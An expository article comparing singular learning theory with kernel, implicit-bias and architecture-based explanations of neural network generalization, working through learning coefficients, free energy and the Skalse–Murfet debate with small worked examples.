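# Singular learning theory compared with kernel, implicit-bias and architecture-based explanations of generalization

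## What the theories are asked to explain

Generalization is the ability of a trained model to make good predictions on data it was not trained on. Neural networks often generalize well even though they have more adjustable numbers, called weights, than training examples. Some network designs also generalize much better than others trained on the same data. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, explains generalization through the geometry of the weight settings that fit the data. Neural tangent kernel theory treats a very wide network as a linear method with fixed features. Research on implicit bias examines which solution the training algorithm reaches. Architecture-based explanations start from the assumptions built into a network's design, for instance that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

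Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs fall from the right answers on the training examples. The test error is the trained model's loss, or its number of mistakes, on examples held back from training. The generalization error is the expected loss on new data minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, so it excludes error caused by unavoidable noise. A model with more weights than training examples is overparameterized.

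A network's architecture is its design, including how many layers it has and what connects to what. Each architecture has a parameter–function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew attention to this map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), and much of the dispute between the theories is about it.

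### Two weights and one example

Suppose the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ takes a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) as input, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 1. The model fits this example perfectly as long as w₁ = 1, whatever w₂ is. On the new input (0, 1), the model outputs w₂. The training example is consistent with both the rule y = x₁, for which the correct value of w₂ is 0, and the rule y = x₁ + x₂, for which it is 1.

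The value of c therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to produce some functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. One source of this bias is the training algorithm. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It never changes w₂ here, because w₂ has no effect on the output at (1, 0). So c keeps its initial value, which is 0 if training starts with the weights at zero.

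The parameter–function map can also determine c. If both inputs share one weight, f(x) = w(x₁ + x₂), the single example forces c = 1. A subtler change replaces w₂ with a product of two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + a·b·x₂. This model expresses the same functions as the original. But if the weights are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, c lands within 0.1 of zero 10 per cent of the time in the original model and about 33 per cent of the time in the product model, since a product is small whenever either factor is. The data are the same and no training has taken place, so the change in the functions' probabilities comes from the map alone.

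Whether each of these preferences helps depends on the target function. For example, weight sharing gives the right answer at (0, 1) if y = x₁ + x₂ but the wrong one if y = x₁.

Explaining generalization involves three questions: how an overparameterized model can generalize at all, why neural networks do so on natural data, and why one architecture generalizes better than another on a given dataset. A theory may answer one of these without helping much with the others.

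### How can a model with more weights than data generalize at all?

Classical statistical learning theory guarantees that training error is a good guide to error on new data when the model's capacity (its flexibility in fitting arbitrary data) is limited. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that this guarantee is uninformative for large networks because their capacity is so high that the bounds don't rule out any error rate. One might reply that training only reaches a small, simple subset of the functions a network can express.

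*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) ruled out the explanation that networks generalize because training can reach only a simple set of functions. Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the training set perfectly with the same training settings, although a restriction to simple functions should have left a high training error. The networks trained on random labels were wrong on about 90 per cent of new images, the rate expected from guessing, whereas the same networks generalize well when trained on the true labels.

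The classical picture lacks a preference among the functions that fit the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. The model stays very flexible and no solution is ruled out, but some are preferred to others. Wilson's example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x, so that the higher-order terms are used only when they are needed to fit the data. In tests on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one at every training set size. This shows, without using a neural network, that overparameterized models can generalize.

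### Why do neural networks do so on natural data?

People train neural networks without adding Wilson's penalty. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) compares a polynomial of degree 500,000, fitted to 50,000 points, with a network of 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. One would expect the polynomial to predict badly, but the network predicts well. Both models have about the same number of parameters, so the difference must lie in their inductive biases.

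In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on functions that turn seven binary inputs into one binary output. They used 64 of the 128 possible input combinations for training and tested the networks on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test set. A ten-layer network did far better when the target function was simple. When they weakened its bias toward simple functions by widening the spread of its random starting weights, its error on simple targets rose sharply. Both versions did poorly on very complex targets.

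So the preference helps only where it matches the data, and the match itself needs explaining. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling a preference "simplicity" does not show why it should suit the world. They know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of a single function to good prediction, as the classical theorems tie the capacity of a whole class to good prediction. The structure of the data may be part of the explanation. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point to regularities that recur across images, sound and text, such as power laws in the spectra of images and in the frequencies of words.

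Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, distinguished this question from the previous one in a 2023 exchange with Skalse. Murfet said that the theory comes close to explaining how overparameterized models can generalize, although open points included whether results for unlimited data apply at practical dataset sizes and how the error of a Bayesian learner relates to that of a network trained in the usual way. Murfet considered the theory far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize on natural datasets. Its specific results then covered only a few kinds of network, mostly shallow or linear ones, and nobody could say what distinguishes neural networks from other models of the same mathematical type. Skalse, whose post denies that the theory explains generalization in neural networks, accepted this as a statement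 of the criticism.

### Why does one architecture beat another on the same data?

A convolutional network detects the same small patterns at every position of an image. Wilson describes how to get one from a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, by deleting most of the connections and forcing many of the remaining weights to be equal. The fully connected network can therefore express every function that the convolutional one can. If the convolutional network performs better on photographs, the reason cannot be that it can express more functions. When the data lack the symmetry that these constraints impose, even the best function the convolutional network can express will be poor, and the excess loss of that function is the approximation error.

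Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why high-capacity models generalize at all from the "2nd-order" question of how changes in architecture or tuning improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well. They address only the first question. They note that people sometimes conflate the two, even though such changes start from a network that already generalizes better than classical theory predicts. A general preference for simple functions does little to answer the second question, because architectures that perform very differently may all have it.

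Which architecture does better depends on the data and the task. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives an exact way to compare architectures in principle, which is to compute the evidence for each. The evidence is the probability that an architecture gives to the observed answers, averaged over its possible weights, and it is difficult to compute.

Researchers also need to check that a difference between architectures is real before they explain it. Convolutional networks and transformers, which let each part of the input draw on every other part, long seemed to perform unequally in computer vision. According to Simon and colleagues, they perform similarly when experimenters match computing power, amount of data and training recipe.

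### What goes into each account and what comes out

Simon and colleagues list the ingredients of a deep-learning system as an architecture, a dataset, a task in the form of a loss, and a learning rule, which includes the random starting weights. The four accounts use these ingredients differently.

Singular learning theory takes as inputs the parameter–function map, the true distribution of the data, and a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data. The theory applies to singular models, in which some weight changes leave the function unchanged to first order. The product model above is singular because, at a = b = 0, changing a alone or b alone does not change the function. The theory's main output is the learning coefficient, a number that governs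 how fast the error of Bayesian prediction falls as data accumulate. The theory does not include an optimizer. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, Murfet acknowledged that nobody has systematically closed the gap between this Bayesian error and the test error of a network trained by gradient descent.

Neural tangent kernel theory starts from the architecture, the random starting weights, the training examples and gradient descent in small steps. From the first two it computes a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs:

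K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how the output at x responds to each weight. The kernel determines how far a training step on x moves the output at x′. In the model with separate weights, K is 0 between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so training on one leaves the other alone. With the shared weight K is 1, and the whole correction carries over. In a very wide network with a suitable starting scale the kernel barely changes during training, and the outputs at every moment, and hence the generalization, then follow exactly from the initial kernel, as the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) sets out. Averaging over training sets gives a learning curve, the expected error at each number of examples. The cost is that such a network learns no new internal features, and Simon and colleagues note that the theory often overstates how many examples a real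 network needs.

An analysis of implicit bias starts from the optimizer, initial weights, loss, architecture and training set, and identifies which solution training selects. The textbook case is linear regression with more weights than examples. Gradient descent from zero ends at the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which in the two-weight model means c = 0. According to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), most theory similarly describes the selection as a preference for a small norm or a low rank, and rigorous analysis is mostly confined to simple settings. The inductive bias also depends on the scale of the initial weights, both overall and from layer to layer, according to several results cited in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026).

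Architecture-based theories start from a network's design constraints and a structure in the data that those constraints match. They typically prove a lower bound on the number of examples that learners without the constraint need to reach a given error, and show that a network with the constraint needs fewer. For example, if the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, a model that shares one weight between the two inputs can learn it from one example, while a model with separate weights needs two. The bound is proved only for a particular data distribution, which is usually much simpler than the distribution of real photographs.

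Architecture plays a part in all of these accounts, so they are not all rivals. It shapes the gradients that make up the kernel. It determines which function small-norm weights represent, and so which function an optimizer biased toward small norms will select. It enters singular learning theory through the map from weights to distributions, as Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam argues in a comment replying to Skalse. Murfet said on AXRP that kernel theory and singular learning theory will probably fit together eventually. People disagree about how much the other ingredients add. Skalse holds that changing the optimizer usually matters little compared with changing the architecture, but many researchers regard the optimizer's implicit bias as essential to the success of overparameterized networks.

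### When one theory predicts more than another

Because the theories overlap so much, comparing what each one predicts before training is more useful than asking which is correct. In a given case, one theory predicts more than another if it specifies something that the other does not, such as the test error at a thousand examples, the ratio between the numbers of examples that two architectures need, or the function that training will reach.

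Simon and colleagues see a physics-like theory of training emerging, which they call "learning mechanics". They similarly want it to make quantitative claims that simple, repeatable experiments can check. In their view, singular learning theory is a programme with the same goal but different tools.

The scale of a network's starting weights can determine whether it keeps its initial features or learns new ones. Kernel theory and implicit-bias analyses take that scale as an input. The nearest counterpart in singular learning theory is the prior, whose influence fades as the data grow. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised this point, Murfet had not worked on it, but guessed that the prior's contribution might account for the effect at realistic amounts of data. Kernel theory and implicit-bias analyses therefore predict more about the effect of initial scale. Singular learning theory can have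 the advantage once features change, because the fixed-kernel calculation then fails and singular learning theory doesn't assume a fixed kernel.

The words "before training" exclude some good work. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) extends kernel methods to kernels that change during training, and derives the expected loss on new data from a single training run, without held-out data. Under the standard used here, that result counts as a measurement because it requires a training run. A learning coefficient estimated from a trained network also counts as a measurement, unless it could have been calculated beforehand from the architecture and the data.

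## What a learning coefficient says about test error

For a small model, one can calculate the learning coefficient by hand before training. The coefficient depends on how many weight settings are almost as good as the best one. When there are many, the coefficient is low, and a Bayesian learner needs fewer examples to predict nearly as well as the best setting does.

### Counting the nearly optimal weights

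Singular learning theory uses the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a model with Gaussian noise of fixed size, this is the squared error up to constants. Let L(w) be the expected loss on new data at weights w, let w₀ be a setting where L is lowest, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the excess loss. Now choose a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(w) is at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

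V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number of at least 1, is the multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, with a uniform prior between −1 and 1. If K(w) = w², the nearly optimal weights are those with |w| ≤ √ε, so V(ε) = √ε and λ = 1/2. If K(w) = w⁴, they are those with |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, 1 per cent of the weights are nearly optimal in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

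The product model from the previous section replaces one weight with a·b. When the true coefficient is zero, K = (ab)² up to a constant. The nearly optimal weights now form a cross around the two axes, and V(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.01, V(ε) is the 33 per cent quoted in that section. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, works through the same loss and notes that the exponent stays at 1/2 although there are two weights.

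A regular model has one best weight setting, and its loss curves upward from there in every direction. The region K ≤ ε is an ellipsoid whose width in each of the d directions is proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. For example, K = a² + b² has λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, only 0.008 per cent of the weights fall in this region, compared with 5.6 per cent for K = (ab)².

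For most losses, λ is harder to find than in these examples. A 1964 theorem of Heisuke Hironaka shows that a change of variables can locally turn any analytic K, meaning one that equals its own power series, into a product of even powers. If a variable u appears in K as u^(2k), and the change of variables multiplies volumes by |u|^h, its ratio is (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and the number of variables that share it is m. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) applies this to a small neural network with three weights and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one of the new coordinate systems, K becomes a²b⁴(c² + 1), with a volume factor of |ab²|. The ratio is 2/2 for a and 3/4 for b, and no other coordinate system gives a smaller one. So λ = 3/4, half the value for a regular model with three weights.

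One can think of 2λ as an effective number of weights. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) makes this precise for a class of mildly singular models. A weight counts as one if it changes the model's predictions to first order, and as 1/k if its effect starts only at order k. For example, the loss w⁴ comes from a weight that affects the predictions through its square, so it counts as half a weight and λ = 1/4.

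### From volume to free energy

The free energy Fₙ is minus the log of the evidence, the prior-averaged probability of the n training examples. A rough argument shows why the volume near the optimum controls it. Compared with the best weights, a setting with excess loss K(w) typically gives the n examples a probability smaller by a factor of e^(−nK(w)). Settings with K far above 1/n therefore add almost nothing to the average, and settings with K below 1/n count nearly in full. The average is then roughly e^(−nL(w₀)) · V(1/n). Taking minus the log gives

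Fₙ ≈ n·L(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

Watanabe proved that this holds for singular models, with a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. For a particular training set, the first term uses the loss of w₀ on that set instead of its expected loss.

In a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains the term through data compression. Describing a regular model well enough for n examples requires recording each weight only to a precision of about 1/√n, which takes about ½ log n units of information per weight. With 10,000 examples, two decimal places are enough. Singular models can need much less information, because many weight settings give nearly the same predictions and any one of them is enough.

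### From free energy to test error

A Bayesian learner averages the model's predictions over the posterior. By the rules of conditional probability, the probability it gives to example n + 1 is the model's probability for all n + 1 examples divided by its probability for the first n. The log loss on the new example is therefore Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ, as Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, points out. Differencing the formula term by term gives the expected loss:

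- n·L(w₀) contributes L(w₀).
- λ log n contributes λ log(1 + 1/n), which is about λ/n.
- −(m − 1) log log n contributes about −(m − 1)/(n log n), which becomes negligible beside λ/n as n grows.

Subtracting the unavoidable loss leaves the generalization error:

expected generalization error ≈ approximation error + λ/n.

Differencing does not quite prove the result, because a bounded remainder could still change by more than 1/n from one example to the next. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, separately states that n times the gap between the expected error and the lowest error the model can achieve tends to λ as n grows.

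We can check this with the simplest regular model, which learns a single average from n measurements with noise of variance 1. The squared error of the estimate is about 1/n. The log loss here is half the squared error, so the generalization error is 1/(2n) and λ is 1/2, as expected.

For the product model, λ is also 1/2 but the multiplicity m is 2, so at n = 1,000 the formula gives 0.00050 minus a correction of 0.00014. The multiplicity still matters at that sample size, although its relative effect shrinks as 1/log n.

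If two architectures can both express the true function exactly, the law implies that the number of examples each needs to reach a given error is proportional to its learning coefficient. Reaching an error of 0.001 takes about 5,000 examples with λ = 5 and about 50,000 with λ = 50.

### Fit against complexity

A large model has many regions of weights, some of which fit the data better than others. Each region has its own lowest loss and learning coefficient, and so its own free energy. Watanabe's review shows that the free energy of the whole model is close to that of the region with the lowest free energy, and that the posterior concentrates on that region.

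Suppose a simple region has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 5, and an accurate region has no excess loss and λ = 50. Without the terms they share, their free energies are 0.01n + 5 log n and 50 log n. These are equal when 0.01n = 45 log n, at about n = 48,600.

| Examples | Free energy, simple region | Free energy, accurate region | Expected error, simple region | Expected error, accurate region |
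|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 345 | 0.0150 | 0.0500 |
| 4,500 | 87 | 421 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| 20,000 | 250 | 495 | 0.0103 | 0.0025 |
| 48,600 | 540 | 540 | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |
| 100,000 | 1,058 | 576 | 0.0101 | 0.0005 |

The switch is abrupt. The odds between two regions are the exponential of the difference in their free energies, and near the crossing that difference grows by about 1 for every 110 examples. A thousand examples past the crossing, the odds are several thousand to one in favour of the accurate region. The learner's expected error drops from about 0.010 to 0.001 over this short stretch. Bounded terms that the formula leaves out can move the crossing by about 110 examples per unit.

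The accurate region gives better predictions from 4,500 examples on, but the posterior stays in the simple region until there are more than ten times as many. At 20,000 examples, the learner's error is therefore about four times what it would be in the accurate region. The delay arises because the free energy sums the losses on all the examples. The accurate region had higher losses on the early examples, and it takes tens of thousands of later examples, on which its losses are lower, to offset them. Watanabe makes the general point that the region with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalization error.

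The same trade-off appears between models of different sizes. In his 2012 paper, Watanabe fitted linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and one hidden layer to data from a network with hidden width 3. He drew 100 training sets of 500 examples each and estimated the free energy for each width. The free energies below are averages, measured relative to the true distribution's score.

| Hidden width | Weights | λ | Estimated free energy |
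|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5.5 | 17,899.8 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 | 3,088.9 |
| 3 | 36 | 13.5 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 48 | 15 | 77.9 |
| 5 | 60 | 16 | 83.3 |
| 6 | 72 | 17 | 87.7 |

The model with the lowest learning coefficient is by far the worst because it cannot express the true function. Its free energy implies an approximation error of roughly 36 per example, which is far larger than λ/n = 0.011. The model with the true width had the lowest free energy estimate in all 100 training sets.

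Above the true width, extra weights add little to λ. Going from width 3 to width 6 doubles the number of weights but raises λ only from 13.5 to 17. A model that fits the 36 entries of the input–output matrix directly, without a hidden layer, is regular, so its λ is 18. The width-6 network expresses exactly the same functions with twice as many weights, but its λ is slightly lower.

### Adding up independent parts

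Sometimes the weights fall into two groups, u and v, that are independent under the prior and contribute separately to the loss, so that K(u, v) = K₁(u) + K₂(v). The learning coefficients then add:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂.

If the sum is at most ε, then each part is at most ε, so V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε)·V₂(ε). If each part is at most ε/2, then the sum is at most ε, so V(ε) ≥ V₁(ε/2)·V₂(ε/2). Both bounds shrink as ε^(λ₁ + λ₂), apart from logarithms. The powers of the logarithm also add, so m − 1 = (m₁ − 1) + (m₂ − 1).

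For example, take the model y = ab·x₁ + cd·x₂, with independent inputs of mean zero and true coefficients of zero. The loss is a sum of two terms, proportional to (ab)² and (cd)². Each term contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient, so λ = 1, and the multiplicity is m = 3. A model with a hundred such pairs of weights, each with its own input, has λ = 50, whereas a regular model with the same 200 weights has λ = 100.

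The rule applies only if the loss splits. If both products multiply the same input, y = (ab + cd)·x, then K is proportional to (ab + cd)². Only ab + cd has to be close to zero, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. The learning coefficient therefore depends on how the weights combine and which inputs they act on, as well as on the number of weights or pairs of weights.

### What the coefficient depends on

Kurumadani's 2024 paper defines the learning coefficient for a trio: the model, the true distribution and the prior. A model with a single weight is enough to show that all three matter. Let f(x) = w²(w − 1)·x, with a uniform prior for w between −1 and 3, and let the true rule be y = 0 plus noise. Both w = 0 and w = 1 fit perfectly. Near w = 0 the excess loss behaves like w⁴, with exponent 1/4. Near w = 1 it behaves like (w − 1)², with exponent 1/2. The region with the smaller exponent has far more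 volume at small tolerances, so λ = 1/4. Changing any one member of the trio raises λ to 1/2:

- If the true rule is y = 4x, the only solution is w = 2, where the loss is an ordinary quadratic bowl.
- If the prior covers only the weights between 0.5 and 3, it excludes w = 0.
- If the model is f(x) = c·x, the excess loss is proportional to c².

The shape of the prior affects λ only when the prior density is zero at the best weights. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians sometimes use because it does not depend on how one parameterizes the model, is zero at singular points. In this example it is proportional to |w| near w = 0, which raises λ back to 1/2. Watanabe's review notes that with Jeffreys' prior λ is always at least d/2 in singular models, so the benefit of the singularities disappears.

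The true distribution includes the distribution of the inputs, so the learning coefficient λ can differ between two problems with the same architecture and target function. In a linear regression with ten weights, λ is 5 if all ten inputs vary independently. If seven of them are always zero, the corresponding weights have no effect on the loss, and λ is 1.5.

Adding layers to a network can also unexpectedly lower λ. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, found this in networks that repeat the same weights in every layer, using their algorithm for computing λ in models with two weights. For example, if one weight w is repeated through D linear layers, the network computes w^D·x. If the true rule is y = 0, then K is proportional to w^(2D), so λ = 1/(2D).

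The learning coefficient λ does not determine the approximation error. A model with no adjustable weights has λ = 0 however badly it predicts. Comparing two architectures on a dataset requires both the approximation error and λ, and singular learning theory supplies only λ.

### The coefficient of a single solution

The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate the loss is around one setting of the weights, such as the one where training ends. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it at a local minimum w* of the expected loss, using the volume of weights in a small ball around w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. The coefficient, λ(w*), is the exponent at which this volume shrinks as ε approaches zero. When m = 1, it is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the nearly optimal region each time the tolerance ε is halved. The model's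 learning coefficient is the smallest local coefficient among the best weights.

In the one-weight example above, the local coefficient is 1/4 at w = 0 and 1/2 at w = 1, although both settings compute the same function, so the coefficient depends on the weight and not only on the function. The ratio of posterior mass near w = 1 to that near w = 0 falls as n^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. Although the two optima predict equally well, a posterior concentrated near w = 0 has half the expected error of one concentrated near w = 1, 1/(4n) against 1/(2n), because the functions a Bayesian learner averages over near w = 0 are closer to the truth.

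The definition applies only at a local minimum. At a saddle point, some directions lead downhill, and *Math for AI safety* points out that the volume then doesn't shrink to zero. Even at minima, exact values are rarely known. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives only upper bounds for many networks with one hidden layer. For larger networks, researchers use an estimate, λ̂, obtained by sampling weights near the trained solution.

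### Conditions for the formulas

The formulas assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, and that the weights lie in a bounded region. They also assume that the variance of the excess loss shrinks along with its average near the best weights. Watanabe's 2010 paper explains that this holds automatically if the model is regular or can represent the true distribution, but can fail for a singular model that cannot represent it, in which case the error may follow a different law.

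The results apply as n grows while the model stays fixed, although *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a version for finite n. Researchers disagree about whether real datasets are large enough for the results to apply. The error λ/n is that of a Bayesian learner. In a regular model, the single best-fitting weight setting does as well as the Bayesian learner in the limit, but in a singular model it does worse, according to Watanabe.

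## Does a lower learning coefficient mean a simpler function or a lower test error?

If two models can both express the true function, a Bayesian learner has lower error with the one whose learning coefficient is lower, provided the sample is large. Some introductions to singular learning theory go further and treat a low coefficient as a sign that the learned function is simple and therefore likely to generalize. In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse quotes a line by Jesse Hoogland that equates complex singularities with fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalization. Skalse denies that the mathematics supports these equivalences.

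### Skalse's argument

Skalse argues that singular learning theory cannot explain generalization because it abstracts away from the prior over the weights and the parameter–function map. Skalse holds that these two determine a Bayesian learner's inductive bias, and that explaining how a learner generalizes requires explaining this bias.

The third premise is the controversial one. Watanabe's theorems hold for any map that meets their conditions, including maps that give most of the volume to implausible functions. The learner does well when the true function is one that its map favours. Skalse calls this "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it is reassuring only if the real world tends to produce the same functions, which the theorems do not show.

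Skalse also thinks it is a mistake to focus on the limit of unlimited data, because classical theory already explains why a learner of limited capacity generalizes there. The open question is why learners generalize from smaller datasets.

### A polynomial with 15 weights

To show that a low learning coefficient can go with a complicated function, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* uses this model:

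f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

In Skalse's example, the only training data is the input 1 with the answer 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and 1 seems the simplest. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more directions in weight space leave that function unchanged. The first version of the post had the weights in the opposite order. Skalse reversed them after a reader pointed out that the original order gave the constant function 14 such directions.

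We can check the claim with the sum rule from the previous section. Suppose the inputs vary enough for the data to determine all five coefficients. The excess loss then behaves like the sum of the five squared coefficient errors, and each coefficient has its own weights. Every coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, and whether its true value is zero affects only the multiplicity.

| Term | Weights multiplied together | Multiplicity if the true coefficient is 0 | Multiplicity if it is 1 |
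|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x² | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| x | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| constant | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The learning coefficient λ is 5/2 for both 1 and x⁴. The multiplicity is 7 for 1 and 11 for x⁴; the first version of the post had these two numbers swapped. Counting free directions gives the wrong answer because the weights in a product cannot all vary independently. If a = b = 0, changing either a or b alone leaves ab unchanged, but changing both does not. The two functions also tie if the single example is the whole data distribution. Changing θ₁ then changes the output at first order everywhere, so λ = 1/2 at every solution.

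The learner is still biased toward x⁴, as Skalse says, but the bias comes from the multiplicity. If each weight is drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, all five coefficients land within 0.1 of their targets about 17 times as often for x⁴ as for 1. The ratio rises to about 51 at a distance of 0.01 and about 250 at 0.0001. If the learning coefficients differed, the ratio would eventually grow much faster, as a power of the inverse distance.

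A different map from parameters to functions illustrates Skalse's point using λ itself. Let f(x) = (1 + θ³)x⁴, with θ uniform between −2 and 2. The model computes x⁴ at θ = 0, where the excess loss is proportional to θ⁶, so λ = 1/6. It computes the zero function at θ = −1, where the excess loss is approximately quadratic, so λ = 1/2. The coefficient of x⁴ is within 0.001 of 1 in 5 per cent of random draws and within 0.001 of 0 in only 0.017 per cent. The two values of λ are swapped if the map is θ³x⁴, and both are 1/2 if it is c·x⁴.

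Adding a free constant v to the first of these maps lets the model fit Skalse's training example with either 1 or x⁴. Then λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3 if the true function is x⁴, and λ = 1 if it is the constant 1. At large n, this learner needs two thirds as many examples to learn x⁴ as to learn a constant. Watanabe's theorems apply to this learner without change.

Skalse also objects to the claim that the most singular points come to dominate the posterior, because it assumes an analytic loss. With the analytic loss (ab)² and weights between −1 and 1, about 42 per cent of the weights with a loss below one millionth have both a and b within 0.1 of zero. That share tends to 100 per cent as the loss threshold shrinks towards zero. With Skalse's counterexample, the loss min(|a|, |b|), which has a kink and so is not analytic, the share stays at about 10 per cent. Many networks use ReLU units, which output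 zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so their losses also have kinks. An analytic function can approximate a ReLU closely, but Skalse doubts that the approximation's behaviour in the limit of unlimited data describes the original network.

### What the replies establish

Murfet accepted that x² can have a lower learning coefficient, λ, than the zero function. In his account, λ measures how much extra information is needed to refine a nearly correct setting of the weights within a given model. Skalse's idea of simplicity is closer to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on a particular network, so the two measures can rank functions differently.

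Dmitry Vaintrob, another researcher in the discussion, argued that statements about λ can still be substantive. He compared them to the principle that light takes a locally fastest path through a medium, which is a real prediction although the path need not be the simplest one. Skalse replied that the theorems are non-trivial but that we learn little from them about how actual networks behave. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob himself objects to using singularities to explain generalization in models with many weights.

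Foré disputed the third premise because λ depends on the map. The theory gives an odd answer for an oddly parameterized polynomial because the parameterization is odd. Foré is right about this, so "abstracts away" is a poor description of λ. But Skalse's conclusion needs only the weaker premise that the theorems do not establish which maps neural networks have or which functions occur in the world, and Foré's reply does not refute that premise.

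Liam Carroll, who had written introductory posts on the theory, called the polynomial example pathological and expected a reasonable correlation between λ and Kolmogorov complexity in practice. Skalse agreed with both points and said a low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. The disagreement is about whether this correlation follows from the theory or has to be assumed.

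Commenters suggested reasons for the correlation. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the breakpoint between them can slide along the line without changing the function, so a function with fewer bends lets more weights vary without changing it. Similarly, if a network of width 3 generated the data, a network of width 4 can fit them using only three of its units, which lowers λ.

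In the width-6 linear network from the previous section, which has six inputs and six outputs, a lower λ goes with a simpler function, if simple means low rank. A formula that Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe published in 2005 gives a λ of 13.5 if the true input–output matrix is zero, 15 if it has rank 1, 17 if it has rank 3 and 18 if it has full rank. Skalse objected that the width argument assumes that the network's inductive bias matches the world, and the same objection applies here.

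Skalse's own explanation is that simple functions take up exponentially more of a network's weight space than complex ones, and that training is roughly like picking at random among the weights that fit the data. If one also assumes that a low λ goes with simplicity, Skalse argues, the machinery of singular learning theory is unnecessary. One commenter replied that any map from parameters to functions that has a short description must give complex functions little volume. This is true of polynomials too, and they can generalize badly. Neither account explains why neural networks give a lot of volume to so many of the useful simple functions.

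By the end, Skalse and Murfet agreed on more than the title of the post suggests. Murfet wrote the error of a network whose weights are drawn at random from the posterior as

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second number that depends on the model and the data. In a regular model ν also equals d/2, so a random draw has twice the excess error of the Bayesian average. Explaining why networks generalize on natural data then becomes a matter of explaining why L₀, λ and ν are low there. Skalse accepted this as a relevant reduction but thought that studying the parameter–function map would get closer to an answer.

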